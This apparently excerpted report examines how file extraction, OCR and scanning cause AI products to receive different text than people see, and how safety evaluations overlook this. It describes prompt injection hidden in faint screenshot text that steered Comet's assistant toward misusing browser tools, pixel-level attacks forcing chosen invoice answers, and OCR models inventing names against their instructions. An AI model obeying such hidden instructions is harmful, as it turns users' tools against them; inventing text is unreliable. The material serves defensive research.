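| Antigravity | 22% | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All products | 64% | 65% | 58% | 88% | 50% | 61% |

The scaled total was the most effective, succeeding in 88% of trials. It misled Microsoft's assistant in all its trials. Every product failed all ten trials with at least one kind of file.

The overall 64% depends on the choice of files. Li used only a few documents for each kind because the chat assistants had to be tested by uploading files through a browser, much as a person would. The ten trials mostly show whether a product handles the same file consistently. Liu and colleagues used 210 documents, ten for each of 21 kinds of divergence, to test seven web chatbots. In all 147 combinations of chatbot and divergence, either all ten documents produced the false content or none did. This suggests that a few documents can represent their kind fairly well.

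Neither study estimates how often ordinary users get wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also tested four programming interfaces, which returned the false content in 48 to 76% of 8,400 trials, but their study weighted rare and common features equally.

### How each product opened the files

The wide gaps between Claude and Claude Code, and between Gemini and Antigravity, may come partly from differences in the tests. Li asked the assistants only to summarise each file but gave the agents more specific tasks, such as finding the total due on an invoice. A specific task may lead a model to examine the file more closely. Li also used a model to judge the assistants' answers but fixed rules to judge the agents' answers.

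The four agents make a better comparison because they received the same tasks and Li scored them the same way. The two that did worst, Copilot CLI and Codex, relied on the text from standard extraction tools. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archives and inspected the parts. Antigravity did as well as Claude Code despite using a smaller model, so how an agent opened the file seems to have mattered more than its model's general ability.

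Unpacking the archive helped only if the agent then looked in the right place. Antigravity did far better than Claude Code with the scaled total, but Claude Code found the pressure limit in the pump manual's footer every time, and Antigravity never did. Agents are not always safer than assistants. OpenAI's Codex did much worse than ChatGPT, at 82% compared with 40%.

A product may also process different file types differently. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise extracts the text of Word and PowerPoint files but usually opens spreadsheets with a tool that runs code. A company that tests an assistant only with Word documents would learn little about how it reads spreadsheets.

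Anthropic has published instructions for Claude's chat application that name the tools for each format. Liu and colleagues report that the application reads spreadsheets with openpyxl, one of the six extractors that returned the stored total in Li's test. This is consistent with Claude's ten failures out of ten. Liu and colleagues ran three Claude models of increasing capability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, through the application, and all three returned false content for the same 16 of the 21 kinds of divergence. By contrast, GLM 5.2's web chat and programming interface gave different results for five kinds, although both carried the same model name.

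The result also depends on the version of the tool. Version 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc left out a text box positioned off the page, and version 3.10 included it. A company that installs the newer version could change what its model reads without changing anything that users can see. Li's results therefore describe the products as they were in October 2026, and any of the companies may have changed its software since.

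A change in how software reads files can also fail to reach files uploaded earlier. According to GC AI's *Supported File Types*, GC AI, an assistant for lawyers, reads tracked changes and comments in knowledge base files only if they were uploaded on or after 18 August 2025. The model could therefore receive different text from two copies of the same marked-up contract if only one was uploaded before that date.

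### Changing only the extracted text

When a closed product gives a wrong answer, outsiders can't tell whether the extractor supplied the wrong text or the model misunderstood the right text. Li's controlled experiment separates these explanations by bypassing the products and giving extracted text directly to three models. In one condition, the text came from running markitdown on the misleading file. In the other, it came from a clean version with the same visible content, stored in a form that extractors read correctly. For example, the clean version stored the displayed total in the cell.

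| Question | Answer with the misleading file's text | Answer with the clean file's text |
|---|---|---|
| Has the organisation achieved a security certification? | Yes, SOC 2 Type II | None mentioned |
| What is the maximum safe pressure? | Not stated | 80 psi |
| What is the total due? | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Was the transfer authorised? | Unauthorized | Authorized |

All three models gave these answers in every trial. They made no mistakes with the clean text, so the questions were not too hard for them. Since nothing else differed, the extracted text caused the wrong answers. Li later made 28 more documents with other values, wording and hiding places, and the same three models gave wrong answers from the extracted text every time.

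The experiment left out the reversed clause because different extractors return its words in different orders. The models were also told to use only the supplied text, so they could not open the file and check. The experiment shows how a model behaves when it depends on a faulty extraction, but not how often extraction is faulty in a particular product.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar control through real programming interfaces. They removed the misleading element from each of their 210 documents and sent the clean versions to four services. None of the 840 answers contained the false content. In three cases where GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only occasionally, they also asked the model to repeat the document word for word. The false value appeared in only a few of the copies, while the surrounding text stayed the same. It therefore seems that the service's file handling varied between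 runs, not just the model's choice of words.

### The same files in Notion

Notion, an application for notes and documents, lets users choose which company's model answers their questions. Li imported the five files into Notion and tested four models, with ten trials for each file. Within this one product, the files misled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every trial, GLM-5.3-max in 80% of trials and Grok-4.6-xhigh in none.

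This is consistent with the finding that the ingestion path matters more than the model, because the records of the models' steps show that they didn't all use the same path. Every model began with extracted text. Kimi and DeepSeek answered from that text alone, while Grok also had a vision model examine an image of the displayed document. GLM did this only for the pump manual, the only file that didn't mislead it. A model can therefore affect its own input by viewing the file a second way, if the product offers one.

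Products could give the model such an image every time, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text. Every extra page also adds another image. Li proposes a defence called Prism, which avoids most of this cost by working out the displayed text from the file itself. OpenAI supplies page images only for PDFs and advises developers who need charts from an Office file to convert it to PDF first. A PDF of the budget made in Excel would normally contain the displayed $1,000 in both the page image and the text.

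## Scanned pages and errors in text recognition

A scan stores a page as pixels, with no characters or cell values for an extractor to copy. OCR software has to infer the text from the shapes on the page, so it can misread a page even if the file contains nothing hidden or unusual.

### How OCR software reads a page

Classical OCR software works in stages, each with its own typical errors:

1. Layout analysis divides the page into columns, tables and pictures and decides in which order to read them. It may join two columns or break up a table.
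2. Line finding locates the lines of text in each block. If the paper lay crooked on the scanner, the software may merge two lines or skip one.
3. Character recognition turns the shapes in each line into characters. It may confuse similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m" or 6 and 8, especially if a resizer has already shrunk the scan.
4. Language correction replaces unlikely words with likelier ones. This repairs "tbe" to "the", but it may also change the surname "Smyth" to "Smith".

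Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) note in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, a study of archive scans, that errors carry forward from one stage to the next. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the program MinerU mistook a whole page for a single block of text and scored below 10%. Many newer engines use a neural network that reads a line without first separating its letters, but most still analyse the layout in a separate stage.

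Suppose the surveyor's report is a scan with two narrow columns:

| Line | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The roof is | The chimney is |
| 2 | sound. | unsafe. |

A scanned page might have two columns, with "The roof is sound." on the left and "The chimney is unsafe." on the right, each with its last word on a second line. If the software doesn't detect the gap between the columns, it reads straight across and returns "The roof is The chimney is sound. unsafe." It has recognised every word correctly, but the text now includes the statement "The chimney is sound".

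### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An error of this kind may have put the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" into scientific papers. Biologists call growing bacterial cells "vegetative", and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but no form of electron microscopy is called "vegetative". According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase in a paper on treating wastewater in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for discussing published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in several others, most of them with authors from Iran.

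Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" is directly across from "electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to scans of two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

They also describe a second possible source. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a small slip in writing or translation could turn the real technique into the false one. A translation slip is the more likely explanation for two Iranian papers that used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. When the publisher MDPI corrected a different paper, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which is also consistent with a slip.

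By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted the wastewater paper for several reasons, including a compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its journals as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that the models had most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could link the error to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named it as part of GPT-3's training data.

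These tests show that some models had learned the phrase, but how they learned it is an inference. GPT-3 could have learned it from the badly digitised articles or from the Iranian papers. It is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it may have memorised a rare phrase that a smaller model would not have retained. Freethink overstates the evidence when it writes that the tests seemingly proved Magazinov's theory. Nobody has shown that a particular author got the phrase from a language model, although it became more common in the 2020s, when language models came into wide use.

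### Errors in systems that search documents

OCR errors can also affect a model that never trained on the faulty text. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software divides documents into passages, searches for the ones most relevant to a question and gives them to a model. An OCR error can make the search miss the right passage, or it can put a wrong statement in a passage that the search finds.

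Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *OCR Hinders RAG*. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images from areas such as law, finance and newspapers. They compared OCR systems with a human-checked transcription, using two search methods and two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. The table gives the average F1 score of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

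| Source of the text | All questions | Plain text | Charts | Reading order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked transcription | 36.1 | 45.0 | 32.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (vision-language model) | 31.1 | 40.6 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| MinerU (separate stages) | 30.0 | 41.4 | 9.3 | 17.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (vision-language model) | 29.6 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 3.1 |
| Marker (separate stages) | 29.5 | 40.1 | 10.0 | 16.2 |

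Even with the best system, the score was 5 points (14%) lower than with the checked transcription. The vision-language models did better on charts, but much worse on questions that required joining paragraphs in the right order. The scores were low even with the checked transcription, probably in part because the models were small and received only two passages per question.

Zhang and colleagues then added controlled amounts of error. Severe recognition errors, which they call semantic noise, cut the performance of most search methods and models by nearly half. Formatting noise, such as stray layout commands, did less harm and mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts, with losses of up to 12.7% in search and 9.1% in answers.

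*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes InduOCRBench, a newer benchmark that focuses on documents that are difficult to scan or parse. The paper tests ten OCR systems on 570 business documents. In one contract, the delivery deadline had changed from 90 to 60 days and the daily penalty from $5,000 to $2,000, with the old figures crossed out. The OCR software recognised every character but dropped the lines through the old figures, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The model that received this text couldn't identify the valid terms and attributed the conflicting figures to drafting errors in the contract.

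The next table compares the average recognition score with the accuracy of the answers.

| Type of document | Recognition score | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
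| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

A watermark tends to garble a few characters, which a model can often work out from the rest of the sentence. But when text recognition misses a strikethrough, it still reads the crossed-out words correctly, so a high recognition score doesn't reveal the error.

Sun and colleagues also compared PaddleOCR-VL, the best of the ten systems, with a perfect transcription to find where the answers went wrong. For documents with meaningful formatting, the search recovered 10.6 percentage points less of the evidence with PaddleOCR-VL, but answer accuracy fell by 41.2 points. The search usually found the right clause, but the clause no longer showed which words were crossed out. On very wide pages, both measures fell by 20 to 22 points, which suggests that the search missed the relevant passages. Multi-column pages had both problems, and evidence recovery fell by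 19.6 points and answer accuracy by 32.0. The pattern was much the same when the researchers changed the search method or how they divided documents into passages.

### Fluent text that is not on the page

When a classical engine misreads a faded word, it often returns a string such as "darnage", which a reader or a spelling checker can spot. A vision-language model draws on what it has learned about language as well as on the image, so it may write a real word that fits the sentence but is not on the page.

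Gardella and colleagues compared the two kinds of system on 175 page images from Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten reports scanned from microfilm. They measured the character error rate (CER):

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of characters the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of characters in the correct text.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
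|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Classical | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Classical | 11.86% | 20.92% |

According to the paper's summary, vision-language models consistently outperform classical systems, but this is truer of median error rates than of mean error rates. Qwen was the most accurate system on a typical page, but it failed so badly on a few pages that its mean error rate was higher than DocTR's. On some pages models left out large areas of text, and on others they repeated the same tokens endlessly.

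CER also counts every wrong character equally. If a model writes "Paraguay" instead of "Uruguay" on a page of 2,000 characters, the three character edits add only 0.15 percentage points to the CER. Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced names of people and countries with other names in this way, mostly where the original was clearly legible. Models also added names to lists of people. These documents serve as evidence in human rights investigations, where an invented name could do more harm than a page of obvious gibberish.

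Most of the models the researchers compared wrote plausible words where a page was unreadable, although their instructions were to mark such text as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same area, which strongly suggests that the words didn't come from the image. Models also corrected some of the original typists' spelling mistakes and left others, so a historian can't tell which spellings are authentic.

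To test how much a model relies on expectation, Liang and colleagues rendered words made of random letters as clear images. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% in its most compressed mode, and from 98% to 62% in a mode that keeps more visual detail. PaddleOCR-v5, which works in stages, lost only 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers scrambled single words in ordinary sentences, DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Serial numbers and booking codes may be especially likely to be misread because they also give a model little context to guess from.

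Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Reading or Guessing?*, which tested five vision-language models and two classical engines on Ancient Greek and Arabic. Jumbling the characters raised the median CER by 10.6 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models and by 2.5 to 6.1 points for the classical engines. The researchers caution that the models may be struggling with unfamiliar letter sequences rather than replacing them with likelier words. On real scans of printed books, training mattered more than the type of system. Kraken, a classical engine trained on similar books, had a median CER of 3.1% in Arabic, compared with 10.5% for the best vision-language model and 24.6% for Tesseract, the other classical engine.

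Correcting the text afterwards does not reliably fix recognition errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model correct the transcriptions without access to the images. The corrections significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but made the output of six of seven worse in Arabic. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on training data, describes OCRerrcr, a small model that flags individual tokens as probable OCR errors. A tool that receives only text can flag a misspelled word, but it has little chance of detecting that a correctly spelled country name is the wrong one.

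### The Xerox scanner fault

Scanners were making plausible errors before vision-language models existed. In July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox machine, and the copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a copy of a cost table, 65 had become 85. The wrong digits were as sharp as the right ones, and Kriesel noticed the error in the table only because such costs are normally in ascending order. The account *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* stresses that OCR was switched off.

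The cause was image compression, in which the machine cut the scanned page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike and stored a single patch for each group. If it put a 6 in the same group as an 8, it could print the stored 8 in both places. A lossless version of the method prevents this by also storing the difference between each original patch and its replacement, a step Xerox's software seems to have left out.

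Xerox at first said customers could avoid the problem by using the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced it at those settings with an even higher resolution, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old bug could change numbers in every compression mode. Ten days later, the company began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines.

This fault is harder for an AI system to detect than most parser differentials, because the scanned file shows 85 to both the human and the model, and only the paper original has the right number.

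### Text that people can barely see

Recognition software can also return text that a person overlooks. Two colours that look almost identical to a person still have different numerical values, so the software can read faint letters.

In October 2025, the browser company Brave reported a problem with Comet, an AI browser made by its competitor Perplexity. Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the browser's assistant questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a page with instructions in a colour close to that of the background. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant read the faint text and treated it as instructions, so an attacker could direct it to misuse its browser tools.

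Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib think Comet may have used OCR, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. A vision-language model that read the image directly could have produced the same result. They give no success rate.

According to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet passed the extracted text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. Making faint text easier to see would not have solved that problem. In Fellou, another AI browser they tested, visible instructions on a web page could override the user's request even if the user only asked the assistant to open the page.

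### Systems that read pages without OCR

A product can give the model an image of the page instead of OCR text. The image shows colours and crossed-out words, and it leaves out the invisible text in PDFs. But the model can still misread the image, and it may invent text, as vision-language models do when they transcribe.

Sun and colleagues tested this approach by searching the OCR text but giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages. Its average accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 73.5% when it received the OCR text. The images therefore hurt accuracy more overall than the recognition errors they were meant to avoid. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may read page images better.

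Dropping OCR doesn't prevent deliberate manipulation either. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) studied Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions directly from a document image. They made barely visible changes to the pixels of 1,000 invoices to force a chosen answer to one question about each. This worked almost every time with Pix2Struct and just under 80% of the time with Donut. Answers to other questions about the same invoice mostly didn't change, so a spot check might not reveal the manipulation.

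The changes exploited how the models compute an answer from pixels, so a person who enlarged the picture or raised its contrast would find no hidden message. The changes also survived when the invoice was saved as an ordinary image file and when each model resized it.

The experiment assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model, including its weights, and the question it would receive. This is possible with an open model but much harder with a commercial service. Forcing several answers at once was harder than forcing one, and with Donut the attack almost never succeeded for even two. Pintore and colleagues didn't run the same attack on a system with OCR, so the results don't show which design is safer. Earlier research they cite found that altered images can also mislead OCR engines.

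Gardella and colleagues suggest combining classical engines with vision-language models, because the two seem to fail in different places. If one transcription of a page has "Uruguay" and the other has "Paraguay", a person can check the scan. Comparing transcriptions would catch many invented words, but not the digits that the Xerox machines changed, because both systems would read the same wrong number.

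## Why safety evaluations usually leave these components out

Outside researchers and users discovered most of the faults described so far, including the missing assistant turn in Kimi K2's prompts and the altered digits in Xerox scans. Yet AI companies run many safety tests before they release a model, and they publish the results in a *system card* or *model card*, a document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Recent cards and a few public benchmarks give some idea of how much of the ingestion path these tests cover.

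### What system cards and benchmarks cover

The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. The tests also exercise, to some extent, the software that prepares the images for the model. But the vision section doesn't give the image sizes or the resizing method, and a safe response doesn't show whether the model received every detail.

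OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It grouped one set into biology, violence and cybersecurity. Some of these prompts may contain invisible or look-alike characters, but results grouped by subject can't reveal a weakness to a particular encoding.

To test for prompt injection, OpenAI used its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan attacks target agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. In the section on these tests, OpenAI reports how often attacks succeeded but doesn't break down the results by file format or converter.

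Anthropic published a card for Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, and later published one for Claude Opus 5 and another covering both Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The table compares the summaries of these three cards with OpenAI's.

| Card | Safety tests include | Product or interface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Requests with images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, computer use | Many tests on the model without production safeguards |
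| Claude Sonnet 5 | Misuse of agents, influence operations, prompt injection | Claude Code for some cybersecurity tests |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same, and harmful requests over one or more turns | Claude's chat site and the API |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The same as for Opus 5 | Claude's chat site for some tests |

Safety evaluations usually test the model alone. Anthropic's tests on its chat site are a partial exception. They found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better there than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic attributed the difference to safety instructions in the site's system prompt, so the comparison measured the effect of those instructions, not of file conversion.

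Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated in 2026. Each covers a model or family of models, and the list has no entry for products such as the Gemini chat app or Antigravity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers prompt injection through data that Gemini fetches with tools.

Public benchmarks have similar limits. HarmBench contains 400 text requests and 110 that include an image. AgentDojo places hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages of a simulated workplace, but its tools return all of these as text. Neither benchmark requires a product to convert a real PDF or Office file.

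Companies may test their converters without publishing the results, and a card's summary leaves out detail, so this small sample can't show that they never run such tests. The published tests all score a model's response to an input, and they reveal little about how software prepared that input.

### One name for several products

Companies rarely explain why they leave a test out, so readers have to infer the reasons from how the companies work. One likely reason is that a developer wants to compare a new model with its predecessor. OpenAI ran many of the Astra tests without production safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. This makes the comparison clearer, but the results apply to a configuration that most users never encounter.

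OpenAI's workplace tests show how much the configuration can matter. The company gave models tasks in realistic email, messaging and sales applications and counted outcomes such as data leaks and unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of such outcomes was 18.8% on its own and 8.0% with the policy users get by default, which tells the model when to ask for confirmation. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%.

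Safeguards also vary by interface. OpenAI monitors Astra for harmful actions that the user didn't request in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, but not in the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI publishes these differences, which shows that reporting by interface is feasible. A similar breakdown for file handling would be useful, since Liu and Ming found that the same model could repeat false text from a PDF when used through one interface but not another.

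### Simulated tools

Some evaluations replace the surrounding software on purpose. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work, kept each earlier conversation fixed and had the model write the next turn. A language model simulated the responses of Astra's tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. The UK AI Security Institute also had language models simulate every tool when it tested whether Astra would attack outside systems, so no real systems were harmed.

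Simulation makes such tests safer, but it can hide conversion faults. A simulated tool that supplies the text of a report may leave out the mistakes a real extractor would make. If a mistake is already in the fixed conversation, both the old and the new model receive it, so comparing them won't reveal it.

To check how realistic its simulation was, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge labelled the simulated run as the real one in 42.6% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a judge that looks for implausible behaviour would probably not detect a missing footer, because the remaining text looks normal.

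### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the models. None of the bugs affected file conversion, but they show how tests of a model can miss a fault outside it.

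The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8% of them, went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small fault can reach many users because each of them sends many messages. If every message had an independent 1% chance of going astray, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once:

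1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30

In reality the chances weren't independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. The share of Claude requests affected also varied by platform. On Amazon's Bedrock, the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

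On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The remaining bug affected how the next token was chosen. Anthropic's software calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but a compiler called XLA, which translates programs into instructions for TPUs, made some steps use more precise 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4002 and 0.4006 both round to about 0.4004, so two tokens may be tied in one step but not in another. These mismatches sometimes caused the software to drop the most likely token.

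Anthropic had added a workaround for this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

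Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It had countermeasures in place for all the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

### Why the evaluations missed them

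Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still reach the right final answer.

The initial routing fault would also have been hard to detect by its effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 0.8% of the questions go to a faulty server. Even if all the answers from that server were wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. The standard error of such a score, a measure of its random variation, is about twice as large:

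√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If the benchmark ran on separate servers without the routing fault, the score wouldn't fall at all.

Users' complaints were a better signal, but Anthropic had trouble interpreting them. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported, which made faulty answers harder to find and reproduce.

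Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, added a check for unexpected characters and began building better debugging tools.

In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticizes the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of software against a known correct result. The compiler bug appeared so inconsistently that a unit test might still have missed it. The criticism applies more clearly to extractors, because a programmer can specify in advance what a faithful extractor should return for a spreadsheet that displays $1,000.

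### Changes between model releases

A card describes a model at about the time of its release, but the software around the model keeps changing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes from spring 2026 that made the coding agent worse.

| Introduced | Change to Claude Code | Problem | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Users found Claude less intelligent | 7 April |
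| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after an hour without activity | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to write less | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

The changes also affected two related products but not the API, so someone who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

The deletion bug is the closest of the three to a conversion fault, because software removed material from the model's input. Claude could still work on a task but had lost the record of why it had made earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions inactive for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

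The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the public version.

An evaluation can also be set up incorrectly. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations, 19 days after first publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

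### Access, ownership and cost

People who test a product from outside usually can't see what the model receives, as Liu and Ming found with PDFs. Government testers can also get incomplete information from an interface. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's API didn't consistently return summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

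Outside testers may also have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. A team with so little time has good reason to use tests it has already prepared, and building a new collection of misleading files would leave less time to test for deception.

Responsibility for the software is often divided too. Anthropic had to work with the XLA team to fix the compiler bug, and many AI products use extractors that other organisations maintain. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 753 developer discussions of security issues and traced many of the issues to complex dependencies between components. They found that the solution to a problem in one part of a system often lay in another. A team that evaluates only the model may therefore have no authority to fix the part that failed.

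Testing file handling in five products, with four file types, 20 document features and ten repetitions of each combination, would take 4,000 uploads, and some chat products accept files only through a browser. But expense alone is a weak explanation for why a large company would skip these tests, since it can pay for many tests when it considers a risk important enough. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 processor for just one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra.

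### Whether existing tests and defences are enough

Ordinary software security tests can miss some of these faults, although one could argue that the faults belong to software security and don't need to be in a model's safety evaluation. OpenAI already runs security tests on some of the relevant software. In its Sandbox Bench, a model tries to break into isolated copies of software, including 14 file parsers, and Astra succeeded against five of them. Such tests can reveal dangerous bugs, but even a parser that no model can break into could return 1,000,000 for a cell that displays $1,000.

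The argument is stronger if security includes the accuracy of data. Nguyen and colleagues define it this way, covering accidents as well as attacks that undermine a system's integrity. Under this definition, a security team could be responsible for conversion faults, provided it also checks whether the output is correct. The model's evaluators would still need to know which version of the software they had used.

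End-to-end red-teaming, in which testers attack a complete product, can find conversion faults without examining each component. Trail of Bits demonstrated its image-scaling attack on finished products, and Aim Labs found EchoLeak in one. But red-teamers mainly find the faults they look for. The four private companies that tested Astra's safeguards for OpenAI looked for jailbreaks that would produce forbidden assistance. An assistant that leaves out the maximum pressure in a pump manual would pass such a test, because the omission doesn't provide forbidden assistance.

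Defences against prompt injection are a better reason for optimism. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards. These improvements should make many hidden instructions harmless, even if an extractor passes them to the model.

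A model that resists every prompt injection could still report the wrong total from a file that contains no instructions, such as Li's budget spreadsheet.

### What public frameworks ask for

Public frameworks for AI risk set broad goals that could cover this software. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations measure a system's performance in conditions similar to real use, and monitor the system and its components after release. An organisation that applied this strictly would run test files through its own product, but the framework lets each organisation choose its tests.

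The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose risks across society, it asks developers to match their evaluations to the expected use, for example by giving the model similar tools and supporting software. The Act requires developers to document the format of a model's inputs and outputs. But a developer could list PDF as an accepted format without explaining that the model sometimes receives page images and sometimes only extracted text.

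OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives more specific advice in the 2025 edition of its list of ten major risks for language model applications. For example, it recommends extraction tools that can detect hidden content, such as instructions in white text on a white background in a CV. Like other filters for hidden text, these tools would not help when visible words arrive in the wrong order.

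## How these components can be tested

A test of this software has to establish what the model received. Developers can record the input that reaches the model in their own systems, but outsiders usually have to infer it from the model's answers.

### Recording the input

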